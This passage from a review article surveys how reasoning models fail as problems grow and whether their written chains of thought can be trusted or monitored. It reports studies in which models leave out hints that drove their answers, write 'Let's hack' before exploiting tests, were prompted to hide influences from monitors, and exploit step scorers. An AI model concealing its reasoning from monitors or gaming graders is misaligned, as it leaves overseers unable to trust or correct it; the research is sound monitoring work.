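No model was best on every task. GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems up to the sixth level but failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth, which Gemini and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. DeepSeek was the only model to solve Rubik's Cube at the sixth level, but it failed early on several other tasks. In Sudoku, GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved the first level, and no model solved anything harder. Users therefore can't assume that a model that solves one kind of hard puzzle will solve another.

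The study is less useful for locating the limits because the paper doesn't say how many disks or pairs each level involves, so readers can't compare its levels with the sizes in the Apple study. It also appears to record only one pass or failure for each model at each level, and a single run can easily be misleading.

Accumulated slips can cause an abrupt collapse, as the last section showed, so Utsho and colleagues also go beyond their results when they treat such a collapse as a sign of pattern matching. They assume that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, yet they use the accumulated-slips argument themselves to explain why the Tower of Hanoi gets hard so quickly.

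### Trivial puzzles that resemble hard ones

All these tests make problems harder. Malek and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, instead tested whether a model is safe to use on any problem easier than those it fails on. They edited 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial and called the set UNPUZZLES.

In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

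The answer is no. The three numbers leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by 3. Each meeting lowers two of the numbers by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the remainders change but always differ from one another. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two numbers would both be 0 and have the same remainder.

The edited version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can now pair up and all turn maroon, so the answer is yes.

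The models did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the trivial ones, often reusing steps from the solution to the original. Malek and colleagues then changed the setting of 64 of the trivial puzzles but kept the logic, for instance by turning the chameleons into football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on these versions. The models could therefore solve many of the easy problems but were misled by their resemblance to famous hard ones.

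This kind of failure is unrelated to length. It can also affect users with practical problems, which are often variations on standard ones. For example, an engineer might have a textbook problem with one unusual condition that might change the answer completely.

Malek and colleagues also found the more familiar drop in accuracy as problems grow, using tasks that people find tedious but not difficult. Given five attempts, OpenAI's o1 could almost always count how often several words occurred in a short paragraph. With three or more words to count in text over ten times as long, it succeeded less than 40% of the time.

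### How far the limits had moved by late 2026

Most of these studies tested models that are now old, and scores on other difficult tests have risen greatly since. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. According to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The later score is for a corrected set of problems, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but corrections can't account for a difference this large.

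ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. At its release in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Both scores came from the same model, run in different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees and what it keeps from earlier steps. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The point at which a model fails therefore depends partly on the software around it. This fits the experiments by Sinha and colleagues in the last section, in which models did better when they saw only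 their most recent turns.

These scores show that it would be a mistake to treat the limits reported in 2025 as the limits of current models, but they don't show where the new limits are. Neither test makes a single problem steadily longer, and none of the puzzle studies above tested a model as new as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra may solve the Tower of Hanoi with many more than eight disks, but we can't infer how many from a high score in research mathematics.

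### Succeeding half the time and succeeding reliably

Reports of progress usually describe the hardest problems a model can solve, but people who depend on a model also need to know how often it fails. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures both by how long tasks would take a skilled person. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time.

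On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortened the horizon by a factor of almost eleven.

This gap is larger than a constant rate of errors would produce. If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. The gap is probably larger because tasks of the same length differ in other ways, so a model almost always completes some short tasks and regularly fails others. A user who can tell which tasks the model will complete may get much better reliability than the horizon suggests.

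Many uses need a success rate far above 80%. METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls linearly as the logarithm of task length rises. Extending that line from the two published figures gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90% reliability and about 7 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is too far from the measurements to take literally, but it shows that a model with a horizon of several hours can still fail often on short tasks.

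### Deciding while the limit is moving

Someone deciding today whether to use a reasoning model usually can't look up where it fails. Published limits tend to apply to older models, and high scores on recent tests come from different problems, often with a different harness.

The best available substitute is a test on one's own kind of problem. It should use the same model and software as the real work, and problems with known answers that go well beyond the size the work requires. If accuracy is still high at twice that size, there is some margin. If the real problems are already close to the size at which accuracy drops, the model could fail almost every time on slightly longer ones. UNPUZZLES suggests also including some standard problems with one condition changed.

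The test needs more runs than most of the studies above used. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and 25 in 25 with a rate as high as 11%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and even then the conclusion holds only for problems like the ones in the test. A new version of the model or the harness can change the result, so the user has to repeat the test after each update.

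As models improve, their remaining failures also shift toward longer tasks. When models could handle only short problems, a person could often check their work in a few minutes, but finding a mistake in a task that takes people hours or days may take almost as long as doing the task.

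## Does the written reasoning drive the answer, and does this change with difficulty?

When checking a model's work takes as long as doing the task, reading its written reasoning instead helps only if the text shows how the model reached its answer. Some researchers test this faithfulness by planting a known influence on the answer and seeing whether the text mentions it. Others alter a step and see whether the answer changes, which tests whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.

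A chain of thought can determine the answer without disclosing everything that influenced it. For example, if a hint leads a model to misread a question, the later steps may all follow from that misreading and determine the answer, even though the text never mentions the hint.

### The hint test

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers C. They ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model now answers A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. The model's faithfulness score is the share of these switches in which the chain of thought mentions the hint. Another hint is grading code that accepts only one option. Researchers can also put a black square next to the right option in every worked example, then next to the hinted option in the real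 question.

Anthropic published the best-known results in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking chain is not evidence that it includes everything that influenced the answer. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases.

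Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 openly available reasoning models. Depending on the model, they mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The rate also varied by kind of hint, from 53.9% for a user's stated opinion to 35.5% for an earlier answer that the researcher had attributed to the model.

The scores also depend on the judge that reads the chains, usually another language model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the test on 30 models in a largely automated project. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 looked far more faithful than in Anthropic's study. With the older Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the same chains scored close to Anthropic's figure. Nobody had labelled the chains independently, so it isn't clear which judge was right.

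Redwood Research also found a flaw in the test. When a hint points to the correct answer, a model that was wrong the first time may get the question right on the second try without using the hint. A chain that doesn't mention the hint may then be faithful. After five attempts without a hint, models had solved about 41% of the questions they had first got wrong. The figures of 25% and 39% are therefore rough, but the finding that models often leave out hints they use has held up.

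### Hints that work through the steps

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought can fail the test because it is incomplete, even if it is not unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced a computation spread across a network. The hint might have shaped the steps, and the steps might have led to the answer, even if the text doesn't mention the hint.

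The hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant chains from three small models as unfaithful. Those chains then went through two other tests. The first replaced the whole chain with three dots, and a changed answer meant that the chain had mattered. The answer changed for over 20% of the chains in many settings, and for 60% in the best case. In the second test, the model was trained to forget a single step and then had to answer without any written reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half the chains contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

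Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and measured how often at least one of k chains mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this reached almost 90% with 16 chains. They take the increase as evidence that the single chains were incomplete. But this measure can never fall as k grows, and it reaches about 90% at 16 chains even if each chain has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. It also doesn't reflect normal use, where the user reads one chain. With the metadata and black-square hints, sampling more chains hardly raised the rate for the small models.

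Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which the hint can affect the answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the chain the model wrote for x, and c_h the chain it wrote for x_h. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then averaged over questions:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint but keeping the chain written without it. The indirect effect is measured by leaving the hint out but inserting the chain it produced. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three question sets, even though the judge had found no mention of the hint in these chains.

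This shows that the text carries some of the hint's influence. It doesn't rule out that the model chose the hinted answer first and then wrote an argument to fit, because a chain that argues for A makes A more likely regardless of why the model wrote it. The judge also found only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint, but the results of the three-dots and forgetting tests held on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

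Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the written steps irrelevant. But for someone who reads the reasoning to find out why a model chose an answer, an incomplete chain can be as misleading as an unfaithful one, because both leave out the professor's hint.

### Having to write and tending to write

*Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* suggests asking why a chain of thought mentions anything at all. If training rewards correct answers, the text should contain intermediate results that the model can't compute in a single pass. Using a hint that gives away the answer doesn't require such results, so there is little reason to mention it.

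In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their case for reading a model's reasoning on the fact that a transformer can pass results from its upper layers back to its lower ones only by writing them as text. When a task has more dependent steps than the layers can perform, the model must therefore use the text as its working memory. They add that people can normally understand this text because the models learned to write from human language.

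Korbak and colleagues distinguish between models needing to write out their reasoning and merely tending to. Models that exploit a flaw in a test often write something like "Let's hack" first, but they may not need to. This habit helps anyone monitoring the model, but it could disappear if training penalises long chains or if the model learns that someone is reading them. When a task requires written steps, the model can't drop them without failing. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much the success of monitoring so far depends on need and how much on habit.

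The argument has limits, most of which its proponents acknowledge. When a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, some of that reasoning must be in the text, but the part a reader is looking for could still happen inside the network. A model could also come to use words in ways that people don't understand. And as models learn to do more within a single pass, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

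"Hard" here means that a task takes many dependent steps, which the model has to write out. An obscure history question may be just as hard to answer, but if the model doesn't know the fact, writing won't supply it.

According to *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that chains of thought are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task.

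In August 2025, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* reported a similar result from a modified hint test. METR used mathematics questions that had whole-number answers and that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email gives the target as 4 more than the solution to a puzzle in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long, so the target is 15.

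METR also asked the models to solve each clue without writing out any steps. If a model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less, METR counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought. It examined 21,272 runs with such clues and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its work on the clue nor mentioned using it.

Anthropic's test is stricter because it requires the model to mention the clue, and by that standard the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR illustrates the difference with an invented chain of thought that works out 7 + 8 × 2 correctly but claims to have seen the sum in a dream. A model that has to write out a calculation can still misstate its reason for doing it.

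Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt that made models rely on them, which may also have made the models mention them more often. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes the claim that monitoring will work whenever a model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer.

### Corrupting a step

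The hint test and METR's version check whether something that influenced the answer appears in the written reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) test whether the reasoning itself affects the answer. They take a correct solution, corrupt one step, delete everything after it and make the model continue from there.

As in the bookshelf problem from the first section, a model that still reaches the right answer has either ignored the error or corrected it. The model has to continue from the existing reasoning because a fresh request for the answer would let it start again from the question.

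Jia and Mu used GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard. They changed a number or an operation in the GSM8K solutions and inserted a false statement in the others, such as one that confidently endorses a wrong option. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. For their main model, Gemma 2 9B, this left 7,691 solutions, from which they made 21,238 corrupted versions.

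The table shows how often the corrupted step led to a wrong answer. The figures in brackets are the model's ordinary accuracy on the whole question set.

| Question set | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

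For each model, the errors spread more on the question sets where its accuracy was lower. Jia and Mu treat the DeepSeek model as an exception because the errors spread less on MMLU than on GSM8K, but that model was also more accurate on MMLU.

### Is difficulty really the cause?

The kind of corruption, rather than difficulty, could explain the difference in the first column, because GSM8K was both the easiest set for Gemma and the only one with numerical corruption. Jia and Mu therefore also inserted false statements into GSM8K solutions and changed numbers in multistep arithmetic, a task from BIG-Bench Hard.

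| Corruption | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors from the same kind of corruption spread much more often on the harder task. The size of the numerical error made little difference. Adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as doubling it.

In a statistical model of all 28,584 runs, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of corruption. However, "difficulty" is a ranking of four groups of questions, so its share includes the effects of anything else that differs between those groups. The kind of corruption also makes a 46-point difference on multistep arithmetic, but those runs are only about 5% of the total, so they barely affect the overall percentages.

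A model might follow an error more often on a hard question for at least two reasons. It may need the corrupted value for the next step, as the working-memory argument predicts, or it may be unsure of its own answer and defer to the text. Among 29 MMLU subjects, the share of errors that spread ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Questions about facts take few dependent steps, so deference seems the better explanation there. Redwood Research similarly found that almost all the models it tested followed wrong hints more often on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on the easier MMLU. The large effect of changed numbers in multistep arithmetic is better evidence for the working-memory argument.

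Human readers found that the automatic labels overstated the effect on BIG-Bench Hard, mainly because the software misjudged some answers that were words or letters. In a random sample, people counted 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases as spread errors, while the automatic labels put the figure at 44%. The human figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order stays the same but the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard shrinks.

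The low figure for GSM8K does not prove that Gemma ignores its own text on easy problems, because the original question is still in context after the corrupted step and the model can redo the calculation in later steps. Jia and Mu tried to separate cases where the model silently passed over the error from cases where it corrected it. Among runs that reached the right answer, the share of silent cases ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions, and only the distinction between right and wrong final answers is stable.

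All three models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and only the DeepSeek model is a reasoning model. For that model, Jia and Mu corrupted steps in the solution it writes after its long reasoning. If the long reasoning was still in the context, the model could have gone back to a correct result there, which would explain why so few errors spread. Another possible explanation, which Jia and Mu suggest, is that the model learned to check its work. In either case, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a step in the middle of the long reasoning were corrupted.

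### Why both ends trouble a monitor

A monitor is a system, usually another model, that reads the reasoning and flags problems. Jia and Mu argue that monitors can fail on both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, the answer may not depend on the text. An error in the steps then causes a false alarm, and correct steps don't show how the model got its answer. On hard tasks, the text does affect the answer, but the model follows it even when a step is wrong, so the monitor has to catch the error before the model acts on it.

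The timing problem is serious for an AI agent that sends emails or changes files while it works. It is less serious when the model only produces an answer, because the user can hold the answer back until the monitor has read the whole chain. The greater obstacle is that the monitor must recognise a wrong step in a problem that may be too hard for it as well. A correct answer is little help in judging the steps, since *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds that the gap between answer correctness and step validity widens as problems become deeper than those in training.

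Easy problems matter more to someone looking for hidden motives than to someone who only wants correct answers. The model usually gets easy problems right, but a harmful action that takes little reasoning may leave no trace in the chain of thought.

### Harder questions can make hints harder to spot

If harder tasks make the text more load-bearing, one might expect them to make models easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found the opposite. They measured monitorability in two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, at several points during RLVR. Most of the tests used hints, and a larger model read the chains and judged whether the hint had affected the answer. The score is

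monitorability = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases cleared

A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in three sizes, monitorability fell as the puzzles got larger. It was also lower on GPQA than on easier science questions from MMLU. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model works out the answer in its written reasoning on easy questions, but may rely on the hint without saying so on hard ones. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

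Training on hard problems also left the 1.5-billion-parameter model less monitorable than training on easy ones. Its average monitorability was 0.39 after 400 updates on easy mathematics problems. After training on hard problems, the average was 0.21, and the score on mathematics was only 0.06. Xiong and colleagues think the model succeeded too rarely on the hard problems to learn consistent ways of reasoning.

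They also found that as monitorability rose in training, the models tended to attend more to the prompt and less to the reasoning when answering. A model could therefore score well on monitorability because it describes the prompt accurately, even if its answer depends little on the reasoning steps. Researchers separately tested the models by altering the end of the reasoning. The results mostly agreed with the score for the larger of the two models, but less consistently for the smaller one.

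### More computation before each word

If the working-memory argument is right, a model that can do more computation before each token should need to write less. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, using Ouro, a family of small looped models from ByteDance. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it writes each token, and the researchers could raise the number of passes in Ouro from the usual four to six or eight.

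In five of their eight tasks, they gave the model the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, they gave it a condition it had to take into account. They then used a monitor to check whether the model's chain of thought showed this information influencing the answer. Since the model would have gotten some answers right anyway, the score divides the share of correct answers the monitor flags by the smallest share that the information must account for. If a model solves a question 40% of the time without the guess and 80% with it, the guess accounts for at least half its correct answers. A monitor that flags 30% of those correct answers scores 30/50, or 60%.

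When the 1.4-billion-parameter model was prompted to hide the influence, going from four passes to eight lowered its score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks did not decline consistently.

Wang and colleagues found no clear link between these changes in monitorability and the difficulty of the task. The health questions and the safety questions differed greatly in difficulty, but monitorability did not consistently decline on either set. Changes in the models' success rate also did not significantly predict changes in monitorability. However, the study had only 32 combinations of model, task and prompt, so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

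Looping alone didn't make a model hard to monitor. Another looped model, with 3 billion parameters, scored at least about as well on monitorability as most ordinary models of similar size or depth. Those models also differed in training, so the comparison within Ouro is better controlled, but it covers only one model family.

### How far the results conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers made harder and what they looked for.

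| Study | What changes | What the researchers look for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The clue gets harder | The work on the clue, or a mention of it | Almost always present when the clue requires writing |
| Jia and Mu | The question gets harder | A wrong answer after a corrupted step | More common |
| Xiong and colleagues | The question gets harder | Signs that a hint changed the answer | Harder to detect |
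| Wang and colleagues | The model does more computation per token | Credit to the information in the prompt | Less common on three of eight tasks |

METR made the clue itself hard to use, so the models had to work on it in writing. Xiong and colleagues made the question harder, but the hint stayed just as easy to follow. A model that can't solve a large logic puzzle can still copy the hinted answer without writing any steps. Both results are therefore compatible with the working-memory argument. A monitor's usefulness depends on whether the behavior it looks for takes a lot of reasoning, however hard the question is.

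Jia and Mu instead measured the effect of the text on the answer. A hint could bias an early step on a hard question, and later steps could then carry its influence to the answer without mentioning it, as in the experiments by Zaman and Srivastava. The answer would then depend on the text, but a monitor looking for the hint would still miss it.

Wang and colleagues asked whether difficulty explains why monitorability changes as a model loops more times. They did not test whether harder questions are less monitorable at a fixed number of loops, so their result doesn't contradict the decline Xiong and colleagues found.

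Xiong and colleagues suggest that models work out their answers to easy questions in the written reasoning, whereas Jia and Mu conclude that the text hardly matters on such questions. Both could be partly right if the text on easy questions accurately describes a calculation that the model could also do without writing it out. Settling this would require running both tests on the same models and questions, including larger reasoning models.

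Anyone with an openly available model can run Jia and Mu's test on their own problems if they know the answers. Outsiders can't run it on the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models because, as Redwood Research notes, they can see only a summary of the reasoning. Changing a word in the summary doesn't change the text the model continues from.

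## Can the steps be checked when the problem is hard?

Even if a model's answer depends on its written steps, the steps may be wrong. When a problem has a known answer, people usually check only the answer. But a right answer is weaker evidence of sound steps than one might expect, and a new problem often has no known answer.

### Right answers from invalid steps

Checking steps in ordinary language is slow and partly a matter of opinion. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to write steps that a program can check.

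The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example includes the path and a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, found it. For every cell it reaches, A* calculates a total, which is the number of moves taken from the start plus an estimate of the moves still needed. The estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. A* then explores the cell with the lowest total. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the cell at (1, 4) has a total of 1 + 2 = 3 and the cell at (1, 2) has a total of 1 + 4 = 5, so A* explores (1, 4) first.

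A validating program replays the model's record and rejects it if it contains an illegal operation, such as entering a wall, or leads to a different path from the model's answer. A valid record therefore guarantees a right answer, but the model sometimes gave right answers with invalid records.

The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes, using only correct records. On mazes without loops, 97.7% of the right answers came with a valid record. For a second model, trained and tested on cave-like mazes, the figure was 81.1%. Another experiment tested a model on searches shorter and longer than those in its training data.

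| Length of the correct record | Right answers | Valid records among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens (shorter than in training) | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 tokens (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 51.8% |

On the longest searches, a right answer is almost no evidence that the record is valid. Length explains only part of this. A single slip makes a record invalid, and a longer record has more chances for one, but if slips were as frequent per token as on problems of familiar length, roughly 78% of the right answers in the last row would still have valid records. Some of the slips may be harmless, such as an illegal move in a part of the maze that the final path never enters.

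Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each training maze with its own correct path but the record from a different maze. On mazes without loops, accuracy was 10.0% after training with no records, 79.9% with correct records and 83.3% with records from other mazes. On cave-like mazes, accuracy was 56.2% with correct records and 89.1% with records from other mazes. The models trained on records from other mazes wrote no valid records themselves.

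As more of the training records came from other mazes, accuracy first fell, then recovered as their share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than content. It's also possible that these models learned to ignore the record's content and used the extra tokens only for more computation.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the steps. On mazes without loops, it raised accuracy from 79.9% to 89.6%, but how often the steps were valid barely changed. On cave-like mazes, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of right answers with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The share of all cave-like mazes with both a right answer and valid steps therefore fell from about 46% to 39%.

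The small models were trained from scratch, and every record in their original training data was correct, so the invalid records they wrote can't be copies of bad examples. The experiment shows that a model trained on correct data can still reach a right answer through invalid steps. It doesn't show how often large reasoning models do this, because those models learn from human language and much more varied problems. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, but they warn that nobody outside its developer knows what that model had already learned.

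### Grading whole proofs

Mathematical proofs test large models more directly, because the argument is itself the answer. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, June 2025) tested ten models on 200 problems from junior high school to undergraduate level, with one attempt per problem.

The best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 59.5% of the statements. OpenAI's o3 proved 32.5%, and four models, including o1 and the original DeepSeek-R1, proved 15% or less. Gemini did better on the undergraduate problems than on the junior-high ones, so school level was a poor guide to difficulty.

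Most failures were steps that broke a rule of logic or algebra, assumptions the model never justified, vague arguments or incomplete proofs. One example of a broken rule is concluding from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d. This is false for 1 < 2 and 0 < 5, because 1 − 0 = 1 is not less than 2 − 5 = −3.

The grader was also a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it could have missed the same kinds of errors as the models at the top of the ranking. People graded a sample of the proofs and mostly agreed with the grader. Where they disagreed, the grader tended to be too strict. For example, it marked proofs as incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even when they applied the theorem correctly. Asking models to look for particular kinds of error hardly helped. DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version rose from 37.0% to 37.5% with the best of three such prompts, which is well within the sampling error for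 200 problems.

These scores are out of date. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where solutions are full proofs. It gave no answer to the sixth problem. Two of its developers described this to Scientific American as progress, and no answer is better for a user than a convincing wrong one. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Few experts can review any one research problem, so grading becomes more of a bottleneck as models improve.

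### Models that score each step

One way to reduce the work is to train a model to grade the steps. A step-scoring model, also called a process reward model, estimates how likely each step is to be correct. The best-known early example comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. People labelled individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and a model learned to predict the labels. Developers can use such a model to choose the best of many solutions or to provide a reward in training. In *VeryTrace* (2026), Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues object that step-scoring models need a great deal of training data and remain tied to one domain.

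People can label easy steps with little effort, but on the hardest problems they may not know which steps are right. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model trained to score steps on easy problems can also score them on hard ones, because the ability to judge solutions carries over from easy to hard problems better than the ability to produce them. They trained scoring models on easier competition problems and used them to select or reward solutions to harder ones.

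Their argument is plausible for many steps. In the fifth-degree equation from *OMEGA*, finding the substitution x = t − 2/t takes an idea, but checking that the middle terms cancel takes only routine algebra. A model that can do the algebra could therefore approve a solution it would never have found itself.

The argument is weaker when the error is an omission, as when DeepSeek-R1 overlooked a link and wrongly reported that no path existed. One can check a proposed path by following it, but checking that no path exists may require repeating the whole search. Checking can also fail as problems grow, as it did when Rameshkumar and colleagues asked models to find errors in longer proofs, though those models were not trained specifically to score steps.

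Using the scores as a reward also creates the risk that the model will learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, as DeepSeek-AI described. The scorer would then become less reliable on the solutions it has to judge.

### Agreement among independent attempts

A user without a trained scorer can ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. The only requirements are extra computation and answers that software can compare.

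Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model makes 11 independent attempts and takes the majority answer. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 92% of the time, but if that chance is 30%, the majority is right only about 8% of the time. Voting strengthens the model's tendency toward one answer, which may be the wrong one on hard problems. With many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but only if the mistakes are spread over different wrong answers.

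When a model answers the same question several times, its mistakes often aren't independent. For example, on Malek and colleagues' trivial versions of famous puzzles, a model that recalls the solution to the original is likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Agreement between models from different developers is better evidence that an answer is right, though they may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

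Voting on answers also doesn't check the steps. The maze models trained on irrelevant records often found correct paths, so repeated attempts could agree on a path even if none of their records were valid. Voting doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs of a theorem may share only the conclusion.

### Translating the reasoning for a program

*VeryTrace* needs no trained scorer because it has a model translate the written reasoning into a simple formal language. Each step has a type, such as a calculation or a deduction, and lists the facts and earlier steps it depends on. A program checks that every step depends only on established facts, repeats the calculations and tests any condition that can be written as a formula. A model judges the rest, one step at a time. If a step fails, the original model gets an error report and tries again, up to five times.

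The translation can also hide errors. A translator that sees the reasoning might leave out a condition that the reasoning violates, so Zhong and colleagues first have a model extract the conditions from the question alone. But they then prompt the translator to add any further assumptions stated in the reasoning. An unjustified assumption, one of the most common errors in the proof test, could therefore be accepted as a premise.

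Repeating a calculation also doesn't show that it was the right calculation. In the bookshelf problem from the first section, a faulty run added 2 parcels to 2 books to get 4 books. A program given the expression 2 + 2 would confirm the result and pass the step.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 30 competition problems from AIME 2025, on planning a robot's route, and on working out family relationships from short stories. The table gives the results when Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking did the reasoning and the model's part of the checking. The last column shows how many of the calculation checks a program carried out.

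| Task | Accuracy without checking | Accuracy with VeryTrace | Calculation checks done by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 90.0% | 80.7% |
| Robot planning | 60.3% | 89.3% | 62–71%, depending on the size of the world |
| Family relationships | 36.0% | 70.0% | 2.8% |

The AIME gain is only two problems. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts, since the model without checking had only one. On family relationships, a simpler method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions did equally well, at 70.3%. The programs do seem to help in mathematics and planning. When a model made all the judgements instead, AIME accuracy fell back to 83.3%, and success on the largest planning problems fell from 82% to 77%.

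### Why the same checker is worth less on hard problems

Zhong and colleagues also tested the checker by itself on solutions to GSM8K word problems. It accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. How much one can trust an accepted solution depends on these rates, but also on how many of the solutions were correct to begin with. If a share v is correct, then

share of accepted solutions that are faulty = 0.097(1 − v) / (0.097(1 − v) + 0.886v)

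| Correct solutions before checking | Faulty solutions among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 1% | 92% |

This checker would make a good model very reliable on easy problems. But on problems that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, nine out of ten accepted solutions would be wrong, even if the checker were as accurate on them as on school arithmetic. The checker is probably less accurate on hard problems, because their solutions have more steps and more of those steps need a model's judgement.

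This matters for the base models in the third section that need hundreds of attempts to solve a problem. If only one of 256 solutions is correct, this checker has an 11% chance of rejecting it. If the checker accepts it, the user still has to find it among about 25 faulty solutions that the checker also accepted.

### Reading correctness from inside the model

The methods so far examine the model's text or answers. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes while producing each token. They collect activations from many attempts, label each attempt as right or wrong, and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations.

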